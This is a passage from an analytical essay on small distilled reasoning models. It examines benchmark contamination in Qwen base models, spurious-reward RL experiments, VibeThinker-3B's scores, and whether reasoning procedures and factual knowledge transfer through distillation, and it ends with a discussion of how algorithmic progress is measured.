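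Zhu and colleagues say that their 32B student learned from the updated R1, on 470,000 problems, before its RL training, but they give no score for that teacher. They compare the student with a different model, DeepSeek-V3.1. The student scored higher on the Codeforces problems (18.2% to 16.1%) and lower on a set from LeetCode, another contest site (65.3% to 68.8%). It was limited to 32,000 tokens for reasoning, half of V3.1's limit. Running the updated R1 on the same problems, under the same limit, would have tested whether the student beat its teacher.

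## Do the small models' scores hold up on new and harder problems?

A small model's high score can mislead in three ways. The first is contamination, where the training data contained test problems or their answers, so the model may recall an answer it couldn't work out. The second is narrow tuning. Even without contamination, a developer who keeps choosing whatever data and methods raise scores on contest problems will end up with a model that is good at contest problems and perhaps little else. The third is saturation, where the best models solve nearly every problem in the test, so a small model can score within a point or two of them even if it would do much worse on harder problems.

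The usual mathematics tests are exposed to all three. Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, point out that AIME 2024 is widely available online, so it is hard to tell whether a model reasoned out an answer or remembered it. They add that such tests don't measure whether a model can write a proof.

### Test problems that the base models could recite

Most of the small models described so far started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) checked whether those models had been trained on the common tests. They gave the model only the beginning of each test problem and compared its continuation with the real text.

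One MATH problem is to count the integers n > 1 for which 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B only the opening words, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". The model supplied the rest of the question exactly, including 2²⁴, then solved it. Mathematical skill can't explain the exact completion, because nothing in the opening words points to 2²⁴. Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model of similar size, continued with a different question.

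The table shows the share of problems that each model completed word for word when given the first 60% of the text. LiveMathBench is a collection of newer problems, and the table uses its May 2025 version.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench | 0% | 0% |

The two tests at the bottom appeared after Alibaba had released the Qwen2.5 models, and Qwen's advantage disappears on them. When given only the first 60% of each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B still answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems correctly, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, Qwen's score under the same conditions was 2.0%.

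Reciting a question doesn't prove that a model memorised the answer, because it might still work out the solution. But Wu and colleagues found that the correct responses often contained coherent worked solutions, some with valid Python code, and they suspect that the training data included the problems together with their solutions. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), Alibaba acknowledges a possible problem with MATH in its report on Qwen2.5-Math, because the collection's training and validation problems are so similar. Similar problems could raise a score without any leak, but they wouldn't usually let a model reproduce a test question exactly.

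MATH-500 scores are therefore the least trustworthy in this field. DeepSeek built its 7B student on Qwen2.5-Math, which probably helped it score so close to R1 on MATH-500. The student trails R1 by much more on AIME 2024, which may better reflect the gap between them, although that exam had also leaked to some extent.

Contamination of the base model explains much less about VibeThinker-1.5B's match with R1. VibeThinker also started from a Qwen2.5-Math model, but its lead over R1 was larger on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024. The 2025 lead can't come from problems that Alibaba's models had memorised before the exam. The later training could still have included those problems, because Xu and colleagues published the model nine months after the exam and drew mostly on public datasets. Wu and colleagues audited only the base models with 7 billion parameters.

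### Learning from coin flips

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used RL to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the DeepScaleR problems, but replaced the usual reward with weaker or useless ones. In one run, they gave each attempt a reward of 1 or 0 at random, with equal probability. In another, they kept only problems where the model's most common answer was wrong, and rewarded attempts that gave that wrong answer.

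| What the reward depended on | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

On Qwen, the random rewards produced nearly three-quarters of the gain from correct ones. With random rewards, Meta's Llama models and OLMo2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, mostly improved little or got worse. Random rewards also did much less for Qwen on new problems. They raised its score on AIME 2024 by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards, but on AIME 2025 all the substitute rewards changed its score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, at most one or two more problems out of 30.

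Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so the improvement must come from something the model already had. Shao and colleagues trace part of it to a detail of the RL algorithm, which ignores a push on a token's probability once that probability has moved by more than 20% in the direction of the push. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a token that starts with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so upward pushes always count. Downward pushes stop counting below its lower limit of 0.68, so on average the token becomes more probable even though the rewards are random. A token that starts at 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6 and doesn't drift either way. Random rewards therefore strengthen whatever the model is already confident about.

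Researchers disagree about which habits this strengthens in Qwen. Shao and colleagues point to what they call code reasoning, where the model writes Python to work through a problem but never runs it. Before RL, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65% of its answers, and 60.9% of those answers were right, compared with 28.0% of the others. RL with useless rewards raised the share above 90%. This can explain only part of the 21.4-point gain. If the two accuracies stayed the same, using code in every answer would raise the overall score from 49.4% to 60.9%, about half of that gain.

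Wu and colleagues think that the model was retrieving memorised solutions, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) starts from the same hypothesis. To test it, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions with up to 20 steps, which no model can have seen. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of these at a time and tested it on another 300. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily, and its score eventually passed the untrained model's best-of-16 score. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on five-step problems that mostly disappeared on ten-step ones. When wrong answers were rewarded, the model's performance collapsed.

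They conclude that this rules out mathematical strength as the explanation, which seems too strong. Long arithmetic with decimal answers is very different from competition problems, and a habit that helps with one may not help with the other. The AIME 2025 result supports their view better, since that exam has the same kind of problems as AIME 2024 and differs mainly in its date.

Other models can also gain from random rewards, which contamination of Qwen can't explain. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training a version of OLMo-2 on prompts in which random tokens replaced the question. When the prompt included an instruction to solve a maths problem above the random tokens, and a coin flip decided the reward, the model's accuracy on a separate test rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Training on the random tokens alone didn't have this effect. The same pattern appeared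 in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The models saw no maths problems during this training, so they can't have learned much from it, and it must have brought out an ability that their starting scores didn't reflect.

A base model's starting score can be low because of how it was prompted. Wu and colleagues found that putting questions into Alibaba's chat format sharply lowered the Qwen base models' accuracy, and that much of the apparent gain from RL only brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B back to its score without the format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a similar criticism of several RL papers. They argue that if training has improved a model's reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the base model with a few worked examples in its prompt, which require no training.

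*Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews the competing explanations and calls the question open, because the studies used different prompts, algorithm settings and models. Whichever explanation is right, a rise in a small Qwen model's score on an old test is weak evidence that RL has taught it anything. DeepScaleR's 14-point gain and He and colleagues' larger gains were both on AIME 2024, an exam that a larger model from the same base family could partly reproduce from memory. Both projects trained with correct rewards, so some of the gain is probably real, but a later exam would have been a better test.

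### New problems of a familiar kind

Xu and colleagues, who developed VibeThinker-3B, took more care to keep test problems out of the training data. They removed training examples that shared n-grams, or runs of consecutive words, with their test sets. They also say they strictly decontaminated the data for RL.

An n-gram filter catches copies but can miss a translated problem or one with new wording and numbers. This matters because Xu and colleagues made many of their training problems by rewriting existing ones. The filter also can't remove what the base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, had already learned, and Wu and colleagues didn't audit that model. But Alibaba released it in 2024, so it can't have memorised the 2025 and 2026 exams.

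AIME 2026 is a cleaner test of some older small models that Xu and colleagues list for comparison. Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Thinking dates from July 2025 and Xiaomi's MiMo-7B-RL from May 2025, so neither can have trained on an exam held in February 2026.

| Model | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B-RL | 70.2 | 76.0 | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 81.3 | 79.0 | 51.6 |
| VibeThinker-3B | 91.4 | 94.3 | 76.4 |
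| DeepSeek V3.2 (671B) | 93.1 | 94.2 | 78.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96.0 | 91.7 | 83.1 |

Neither older model did much worse on the exam it couldn't have been trained on, and MiMo did better. This is good evidence that small models' skill at AIME-style problems is real. VibeThinker-3B appeared four months after AIME 2026, so it could have been trained on those problems, but the older models' results make its score easier to believe.

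Xu and colleagues' best evidence that VibeThinker-3B generalises comes from eight LeetCode contests held between 25 April and 31 May 2026. Each contest had four problems, and the model attempted each problem four times in Python. An attempt counted as correct only if its first submission passed all the hidden tests.

| Model | Accepted, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 128 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 127 |
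| Gemini 3 Flash | 124 |
| VibeThinker-3B | 123 (96.1%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 122 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 111 |
| GLM-5 | 98 |

The last contest ended about two weeks before Xu and colleagues published the model, so the model had little chance to memorise the problems. A 3-billion-parameter model can evidently write correct programs for problems published after most of its training.

We can learn much less from the ranking. The 128 attempts cover only 32 problems. Four of VibeThinker-3B's five failed attempts came in a single contest, where seven other models also had exactly 12 of 16 accepted. They probably all failed the same hard problem every time, so the gap between VibeThinker and the top two models may come down to one problem. GPT-5.3-Codex solved everything, so we can't tell from these contests how much harder a problem it could handle. GLM-5 had 25 fewer attempts accepted than VibeThinker,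 even though it beat VibeThinker on every mathematics and coding benchmark where Xu and colleagues list scores for both. The ranking must therefore depend on something besides ability, perhaps the settings under which each model ran.

The difference between 96% and 99% also grows when a task has many steps. If a job had 20 steps, each as hard as a LeetCode problem, and one mistake spoiled the result, a model with VibeThinker's acceptance rate would complete 45% of such jobs correctly, and one with Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate would complete 85%.

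VibeThinker's developers measured all of its scores themselves. Raschka, in *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training*, notes that the rival models' scores come from published reports and leaderboards, not from running every model in the same set-up. He analyses the scores but doesn't retest the models. Independent results can differ by several points. DeepScaleR, for example, scored 3 to 5 points lower on AIME 2024 when other groups tested it. A similar drop would still leave VibeThinker-3B far ahead of other models its size, but it would weaken the claim that it matches the flagship models.

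### Harder problems

The models' scores differ more on tests where they are further from the maximum score. The two older small models in the table above scored more than 20 points lower on the olympiad-level problems of IMO-AnswerBench than on AIME 2026. VibeThinker-3B scored 18 points lower, DeepSeek V3.2 16 points lower and Gemini 3 Pro less than 9 points lower.

VibeThinker's 76.4 is still very high for a model its size. The best of the other models with 14 billion parameters or fewer scored 63.4, the May 2025 update to R1 scored 60.8, and GPT-5 scored 76.0. With 400 problems, chance can move a score by about two points either way, so the difference between VibeThinker and GPT-5 is too small to separate them, while the 7-point gap to Gemini 3 Pro is probably real. Grading adds some uncertainty because answers to these problems can take complicated forms. Xu and colleagues used a language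 model as well as fixed rules to judge them, and the other models' scores may come from stricter or more lenient graders.

The results vary in a similar way in programming. On LiveCodeBench v6, VibeThinker-3B scored within two points of the much larger LongCat Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-OSS-120B. On OJBench, a harder set of programming problems, it scored 38.6, close to LongCat Flash (40.7) and GPT-OSS-120B (41.5) but well behind DeepSeek V3.2 (48.4) and Gemini 3 Pro (58.8). Xu and colleagues made these comparisons in June 2026, and developers have released stronger large models since then, so the gap to the best models is probably larger now.

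These gaps are consistent with narrow tuning but don't prove it. Epoch AI suspects that distilled models are more likely to be "benchmaxxed", or optimised for particular benchmarks in ways that reduce general ability. It would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad range of abilities. Chandra, in *Does Reasoning Require Scale?*, is more optimistic about small models but accepts that most of the evidence comes from mathematics, where answers are unusually easy to check. He thinks large models still have the advantage on new types of problem and on long chains of reasoning, where a small model's errors accumulate.

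Even IMO-AnswerBench checks only final answers, and a model can reach a right answer through an invalid argument. In the problem about the sum of square roots, a solver who assumes that the staircase path can be straightened into a single line will get 12. A full proof also has to show that some positive numbers adding up to 17 make the path straight. Olympiad graders take marks off for omitting a step like this, but checking only the final answer doesn't detect the omission.

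Xu and colleagues report no scores for VibeThinker-3B on an olympiad with graded proofs or on any long coding or agent task. They also report none on three well-known hard tests: FrontierMath (research-level mathematics), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many subjects) and ARC-AGI (puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples). Raschka adds that, according to its documentation, the model was not trained to use tools or do agentic programming. The missing tests would show whether its skill extends beyond short problems with checkable answers, so the claim that it performs at the frontier applies only to the kinds of problem it was trained on.

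*OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) compares the scores of several other small models, each with 8 billion parameters, that developers trained for agent tasks. The comparison includes two versions of SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real bugs in open-source software, and Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests whether it can complete tasks on a computer's command line.

| Model | SWE-bench, two versions (%) | Terminal-Bench 2.0 (%) |
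|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no agent training | 13.7 and 13.2 | 2.2 |
| SWE-Lego-Qwen3-8B | 42.3 and 37.6 | 0.7 |
| SERA-8B | 31.7 and 31.5 | 2.6 |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 21.7 and 22.1 | 13.1 |

Training for bug-fixing roughly tripled SWE-Lego's score on SWE-bench, but the model scored almost zero on Terminal-Bench. Nemotron-Terminal, which was trained on terminal work, had the best Terminal-Bench score of the four models but still failed 87% of the tasks. Its gain on SWE-bench shows that some skill carries over from one kind of agent task to another. But for an 8B model, a good score on either benchmark is a poor predictor of its score on the other, and no model in the table comes as close to a perfect score on its benchmark as VibeThinker-3B does on AIME.

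## Does distillation transfer reasoning procedures, factual knowledge, or both?

Mathematics contests require long reasoning but very little knowledge. The problem about the sum of square roots can take thousands of tokens to solve, but it needs only a few standard results, such as Pythagoras' theorem and the factoring of a difference of squares. Answering "Where is Benedict located?" takes one fact and no reasoning. If a small model has room for the reasoning but not for the facts, distillation could help it keep up with the frontier in mathematics but leave it far behind in medicine.

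### The compression-coverage hypothesis

Xu and colleagues propose the Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis in their report on VibeThinker-3B. They say that reasoning with checkable answers consists of searching for a solution, satisfying constraints, correcting errors and combining steps. Because these operations recur in every problem, a model can compress them into a compact core. Broad knowledge depends on coverage, because a model has to store many separate facts, concepts and rare cases. On this view, a small model can reach the top tier in reasoning, but broad knowledge still requires a large one.

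Their evidence is that VibeThinker-3B tied with the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek V3.2 on the AIME 2026 math exam but scored 70.2 to DeepSeek's 82.4 on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test. The sixteen top-tier models in the same comparison all scored between 80.1 and 91.9 on GPQA. Letting VibeThinker make 32 attempts and check its own claims raised its GPQA score only to 72.9.

The hypothesis doesn't specify how many parameters a fact or a reasoning core needs, so one model's scores are only a weak test of it. Other researchers have measured parts of it separately.

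### How many facts fit in a parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on biographies of invented people. Each person had a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, all chosen at random, so a model could only answer questions about them by storing the facts. Storing a birth date drawn from 67,200 possibilities takes at least about 16 bits, and storing all five attributes takes at least about 47. After enough training, models of many sizes stored about 2 bits per parameter.

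At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 3 billion parameters could hold 6 billion bits, or nearly 130 million such biographies, not counting the names. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a 7B model could hold all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks.

Real models fall well short of this because their training data is much less favourable. Reaching the 2-bit figure takes about 1,000 exposures to each fact, and with 100 exposures it drops to 1 bit. When seven-eighths of the training text was useless, storage of the useful facts fell by a factor of 20 at 100 exposures, although marking the useful text with a special token reduced the drop to a factor of two. A developer who chose the text carefully could therefore fit much more knowledge into a small model than most small models now hold.

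*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026; not Allen-Zhu's co-author) tested what real models know, using 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. The questions cover facts such as the year a museum opened or the research field of a little-known computer scientist. Across 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose by about 15.9 points for every tenfold increase in size. This implies a gap of about 37 points between a 3B model and a 671B one.

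Li then checked whether newer models know more than older ones of the same size. The table shows the average monthly gain at a fixed size. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of the MMLU exam, and SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions.

| Test | Gain per month (points) | Models compared |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 1.99 | 30 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.82 | 25 |
| Li's factual questions | 0.13 | 100 |
| SimpleQA | 0.03 | 10 |

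Between 2023 and 2026, improved training made models of a given size much better at graduate-level science questions but hardly any better at recalling obscure facts. The gain on Li's questions is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Part of the link between size and score comes from how Li chose the questions. Li used six reference models of increasing size to set the tiers, and dropped the roughly 15% of questions that a larger model missed and a smaller one got right, which favours questions on which size helps. The SimpleQA result doesn't have this problem, but it is based on only ten models. Li also counts refusals as wrong answers, so the scores understate the knowledge of cautious models.

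R1 uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token. Li also found that, among models built this way, total parameter count predicted factual accuracy better than the number used per token. So on factual questions, the 400-fold gap in total parameters between R1 and VibeThinker-1.5B is a better measure of the smaller model's disadvantage than the 25-fold gap in parameters used per token.

### Why one procedure can answer many questions

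A table of the products of every pair of three-digit numbers would have 810,000 entries. Long multiplication replaces it with the times tables and a few rules. Reasoning could be compressible for the same reason, if models learn general methods rather than just storing solved examples.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) studied how pretraining data influenced the answers of two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line through two points. The researchers estimated how much each of 5 million pretraining documents had raised or lowered the probability of each answer. They used an approximation because an exact calculation would require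 retraining the model without each document in turn.

Documents that helped with one slope question usually helped with other slope questions, even though the numbers were different. Different factual questions mostly relied on different documents. The 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions for the 7B model and 30% for the 35B model. They almost never contained the answer to a mathematical question, even when it appeared elsewhere in the sample, but they often contained a method, such as a formula or code for computing a slope.

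*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) describes training models on abstract, structured data before ordinary text. This improved what they later learned from language, code and mathematics, so at least some useful procedures don't depend on facts about the world.

Ruis and colleagues tested easy mathematics, choosing tasks on which the models already scored at least 80%, and they found shared methods only within a single type of question. An olympiad problem may need an unusual theorem or a trick that appears in few documents. A model has to store those just as it stores dates and places, which makes procedures and facts hard to separate. Kim and colleagues suggested that distillation extends a student's range only by adding new knowledge, but they tested on mathematics problems, so that knowledge was mathematical.

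### Do students learn the teacher's way of reasoning?

Two studies of students distilled from reasoning models reached nearly opposite conclusions. *ReJump* (2025) represents each reasoning trace as a tree of steps, with jumps between them when the model checks its work or changes approach. In most cases the students' trees and jumps resembled the teacher's more than the base model's. A smaller share of the students' attempted solutions were correct, but they got more final answers right because they tried more solutions, and more varied ones. We would expect this if the students had learned to search.

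*Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) compared how much a model reasons about each problem with how long people take to answer it. The correlation was 0.64 for R1 and 0.53 for the base models, but only 0.34 for the students. The students' internal representations also resembled R1's slightly less than the base models' did, though the difference could be due to chance. The study concludes that the students failed to internalise R1's way of reasoning.

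Both findings could be true, because a student can copy what a search looks like without learning which problems need a long one. The smallest students in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, which repeated themselves and never stopped, are an extreme case. If this explanation is right, students learn methods from traces more readily than they learn when to use them.

### What the students remember

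Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, tested how accurately R1 and four of its students answer factual questions without access to documents or search. SimpleQA has 4,326 questions that its creators selected to be hard for GPT-4, and TriviaQA has 17,944 easier ones. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. "Before" is the score of the model each student started from or, for R1, the score of DeepSeek-V3's chat version.

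| Model | SimpleQA, before | SimpleQA, after | TriviaQA, before | TriviaQA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B student | 7.2 | 3.9 | 63.2 | 47.2 |
| Qwen 14B student | 5.1 | 5.2 | 64.3 | 58.6 |
| Qwen 32B student | 9.7 | 7.4 | 64.1 | 63.0 |
| Llama 70B student | 21.9 | 16.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 |
| R1 | 23.8 | 28.5 | 76.8 | 79.0 |

R1 answered 28.5% of the SimpleQA questions correctly, but the 32B student trained on 800,000 examples answered only 7.4% correctly, less than before its training. All four students' average scores on the two tests fell. The best predictor of a student's knowledge after training was its starting model's knowledge, which agrees with what Gudibande and colleagues found for the imitation models of 2023.

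These students had little chance to learn facts, since nearly all their training text was mathematics and code. If a fact appeared in only one trace, a student saw it just two or three times during training, compared with hundreds of times in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments. The results show that traces about mathematics don't pass on general knowledge as a side effect, but they leave open whether a developer could distil facts deliberately.

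Some evidence suggests that facts, including false ones, can spread between models. Li measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to obscure questions they both got wrong. The median rate for models from different companies was zero, but Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 matched GPT-4o and models from Meta, Mistral and Alibaba 36% to 50% of the time. Li considers this consistent with heavy training on the outputs of several other models, but reports no confirmation from Baidu. Most of these comparisons also rest on a small number of shared errors.

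Forgetting alone probably doesn't explain the decline in the students' factual scores. Yao and colleagues reached this conclusion after measuring how much training had changed the models' parameters. They found that the students often repeated the same flawed line of thought in different words, or gave a final answer that didn't match their reasoning. Most models trained by RL alone also got worse, so distillation isn't the only cause. The DAPO model, which started from the same 32B base model as R1's student, fell from 9.7 to 5.9 on SimpleQA.

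More reasoning does little to recover missing facts. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that when R1's 14B student made fewer false claims after thinking longer, it was mostly because it declined to answer, not because it remembered the right answer. Li compared 30 models with and without a thinking mode and found an average gain of 2.3 points. The gain was largest on moderately obscure facts and disappeared on the most obscure, so thinking can help a model recall stored facts but can't supply missing ones.

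### Is GPQA a test of knowledge?

Xu and colleagues treat GPQA as a test of knowledge, but in Li's data, model size explained 52% of the variation in GPQA scores, compared with 90% of the variation in the same models' scores on factual questions. The table below uses Xu and colleagues' figures to compare GPQA with the olympiad-level problems of IMO-AnswerBench.

| Model | Parameters | IMO-AnswerBench | GPQA Diamond |
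|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 3B | 28.7 | 41.7 |
| VibeThinker-3B | 3B | 76.4 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4B | 48.7 | 76.2 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 14B | 46.2 | 81.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20B | 61.9 | 71.5 |
| R1, May 2025 update | 671B | 60.8 | 81.0 |

Two models with 3 billion parameters differ by 28 points on GPQA, a 4B model beats a 20B one, and a 14B model matches the updated R1. Storage limits can't explain these results. The choice of training data probably explains much of the variation, and contamination may explain some, since GPQA's questions have been public since 2023. Qwen3.5-4B is 28 points worse than VibeThinker at olympiad problems but 6 points better at science, which supports the idea that reasoning and factual knowledge are partly separate. But this result also means that VibeThinker's gap on GPQA isn't due only to its small size.

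The VibeThinker models are consistent with this. The 1.5B model scored 46.7 on GPQA and the 3B model scored 70.2, whereas doubling a model's size adds only about 5 points on Li's factual questions. Unlike the 1.5B model, the 3B model had also gone through a stage of RL on science questions, which may have mattered more than the extra parameters.

Much of the 1.5B model's rise on GPQA may only reflect learning to give usable answers, because its base model scored 16.4, which is worse than random guessing. Xu and colleagues instead described the rise as a substantial improvement in professional knowledge.

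So GPQA is weak evidence for the hypothesis, and the SimpleQA and Li results are better evidence for its claim about facts. They also suggest that a small model can come closer to frontier models on science exams than VibeThinker's scores imply, as long as the questions test reasoning from widely taught material.

### Procedures need room too

The claim that reasoning compresses into a small core is harder to confirm. The models distilled from R1 were all trained on the same traces, but their AIME 2024 scores fell from 72.6 at 32B parameters to 28.9 at 1.5B. VibeThinker-1.5B, the same size as the smallest of them, later scored 80.3, which means much of the drop came from the training method rather than limited capacity.

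The programming test OJBench, unlike AIME, still separates the best models. The table shows each large model's lead over VibeThinker-3B in Xu and colleagues' comparison. A negative number means the small model was ahead.

| Large model | Lead on OJBench (points) | Lead on GPQA Diamond (points) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | −13.2 | 13.1 |
| R1, May 2025 update | −5.0 | 10.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.9 | 9.9 |
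| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9.8 | 12.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16.1 | 17.4 |
| GLM-5 | 16.4 | 15.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20.2 | 21.7 |

Compared with the 2025 models in the top rows, VibeThinker was better or nearly as good at programming and clearly worse at science, which fits the hypothesis well. It trailed the strongest models, in the bottom rows, by about as much in programming as in science. Points on the two tests aren't equivalent, but programming problems have checkable answers and require few facts, so the hypothesis doesn't predict such a large programming gap.

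One plausible explanation is that harder problems need more procedures, or longer chains of them, than 3 billion parameters can hold. If so, the gap between small models and the frontier will grow as the frontier moves to harder problems. Another is that developers of small models need some months to collect better traces and improve their training methods. In that case, small models would keep following the frontier in programming at a roughly constant delay, as VibeThinker followed o3 and R1.

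### Fields that depend on many facts

Much professional work needs both reasoning and facts. Suppose a diagnosis depends on five separate facts, and a model has a 90% chance of recalling each one. It will recall all five 59% of the time. A smaller model with a 60% chance of recalling each will recall all five only 8% of the time, even if it reasons just as well. A modest gap in knowledge can therefore produce a large gap in performance, in legal advice and scientific research as well as in diagnosis.

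*Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) examined distillation in medicine. The distilled model answered more multiple-choice questions correctly than the base model, and its confidence matched its accuracy better. But its reasoning was less factually accurate, according to a step-by-step check by a language model. Judging the student by its final answers alone would therefore overstate how much medicine it had learned.

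The study stopped the student's reasoning at successive points and recorded which option the model preferred at each one. The reasoning did influence the answer, which ruled out the simplest explanation, that the student picks an answer first and then writes a justification for it. But more of the reasoning was false, so the student may be worse than the model it started from for a doctor who reads the explanation as well as the answer.

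### Can a small model look facts up?

A model that can search the web or a database doesn't need to store every fact. Li cites a 2023 study by Mallen and colleagues in which retrieval worked for less popular facts that the models couldn't recall.

In the diagnosis example, suppose that whenever either model lacks a fact, it searches and finds it 90% of the time. The smaller model then has each fact 96% of the time and all five 82% of the time, up from 8%. The larger model improves from 59% to 95%. Search cuts the gap from 51 points to about 14, and the smaller model with search does better than the larger one without it.

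This calculation assumes that the model always detects a missing fact. If the smaller model does so only half the time, it has all five facts in 29% of cases. Chandra considers this failure to detect missing facts the main weakness of small models. He believes they are confidently wrong about as often as they are confidently right, but he gives no measurements.

In the medical study, the student made more factual errors after distillation, but the rate at which it hedged barely changed, from 0.40 to 0.42. Hedged steps were still about 23 percentage points more likely to be wrong than the others, so its hedging remained informative, but it didn't hedge often enough for its new error rate. Given one wrong step and one right step, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations identified the wrong one about 82% of the time. A developer might be able to use a signal like this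 to decide when the model should search.

Reasoning training can also damage a model's ability to search. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) measured how often models fabricate things when using tools. R1's 7B student did so more often than the chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of distillation, because DeepSeek built the student on a specialised mathematics model, not on the chat model. But switching on reasoning mode in Alibaba's Qwen3 models also raised the rate, with no change in parameters. Small models trained specifically for tool use may do better, though the 8B agents described earlier still failed most command-line tasks.

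Search may help least on GPQA ("Google-proof Q&A"), the test where VibeThinker's gap is best known. Its questions are designed to be hard to answer with a web search. Even after finding pages that mention the relevant specialist concepts, a reader has to understand them well enough to combine them. A small model with a good search tool could therefore come close to a large one on questions about dates, places and documented drug interactions, but still trail it on questions where the hard part is understanding the retrieved text.

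## Do distilled gains count as algorithmic progress?

People who measure AI progress usually define algorithmic progress as a fall in the training compute needed to reach a given capability, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, or single arithmetic steps). If one developer uses 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a certain score and another reaches it a year later with 2 × 10²⁴, the compute needed has fallen fourfold. Training a small model on a large model's traces seems to fit this definition, but the large model also took compute to train. The definition also covers two kinds of progress that can happen at very different speeds.

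### Catching up and moving ahead

Suppose a new network design halves the compute needed for every level of capability. A developer with a small compute budget can now match last year's best model with half the compute previously needed. The developer with the largest budget, say 10²⁵ FLOP, can use all of it to train a model that would previously have taken 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Researchers say this doubles the developer's "effective compute".

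Distillation helps developers with small compute budgets much more than those with the largest. Epoch AI makes this point in a note to *The least understood driver of AI progress*. If nobody has spent more than 10²⁵ FLOP on a model, distillation reduces the compute needed to reach existing capabilities, but a developer with 10²⁵ FLOP can't use it to reach higher ones.

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) separates the two effects in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Catch-up progress is what the cheap model C achieved in the earlier example, and anyone with release dates, test scores and estimates of training compute can measure it. Frontier progress is the improvement that better methods bring to the most capable models, for a given growth in compute. Measuring it directly would require training a model with an old method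 and today's compute, which almost nobody does. Researchers instead train models of several sizes with the old method and extrapolate.

Scher expects catch-up to be faster in some respects, partly because a strong model can write training data for weaker ones and partly because one developer's success shows others that a goal is reachable.

### How fast is the compute requirement falling?

The most cited estimate of algorithmic progress comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 that had been tested on predicting the next token in text from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank, a collection based on newspaper text. They started from a standard formula in which a model's prediction error falls as its parameters and training tokens increase. They then let each parameter and token count for more each year,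 and fitted the rate of increase to the data.

By this measure, the compute needed to reach a given error halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), a 2.7-fold fall per year that is usually rounded to 3. The estimate covers only pre-training, so it leaves out everything a model learns from reasoning traces afterward.

The fit assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, which they don't. According to Epoch AI's article, whose author also worked on the 2024 paper, the researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make the estimated growth rate too low, or as much as nine times too high.

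Predicting Wikipedia text is also a long way from solving competition problems. In Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to place every model on a single scale of capability. GPT-4 stands at 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 at 2.65. They then described each model by the equation

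C = k ln F + b

where C is its capability, F its training compute, k the benefit of extra compute and b the quality of its training method. They estimated k from three families of Llama models, whose members differ mainly in size, and got an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models of each date, b rose by 0.297 a year. Getting the same gain from compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6 times as much compute. Because k comes from only twelve models, the rate could be anywhere from 1 to 50.

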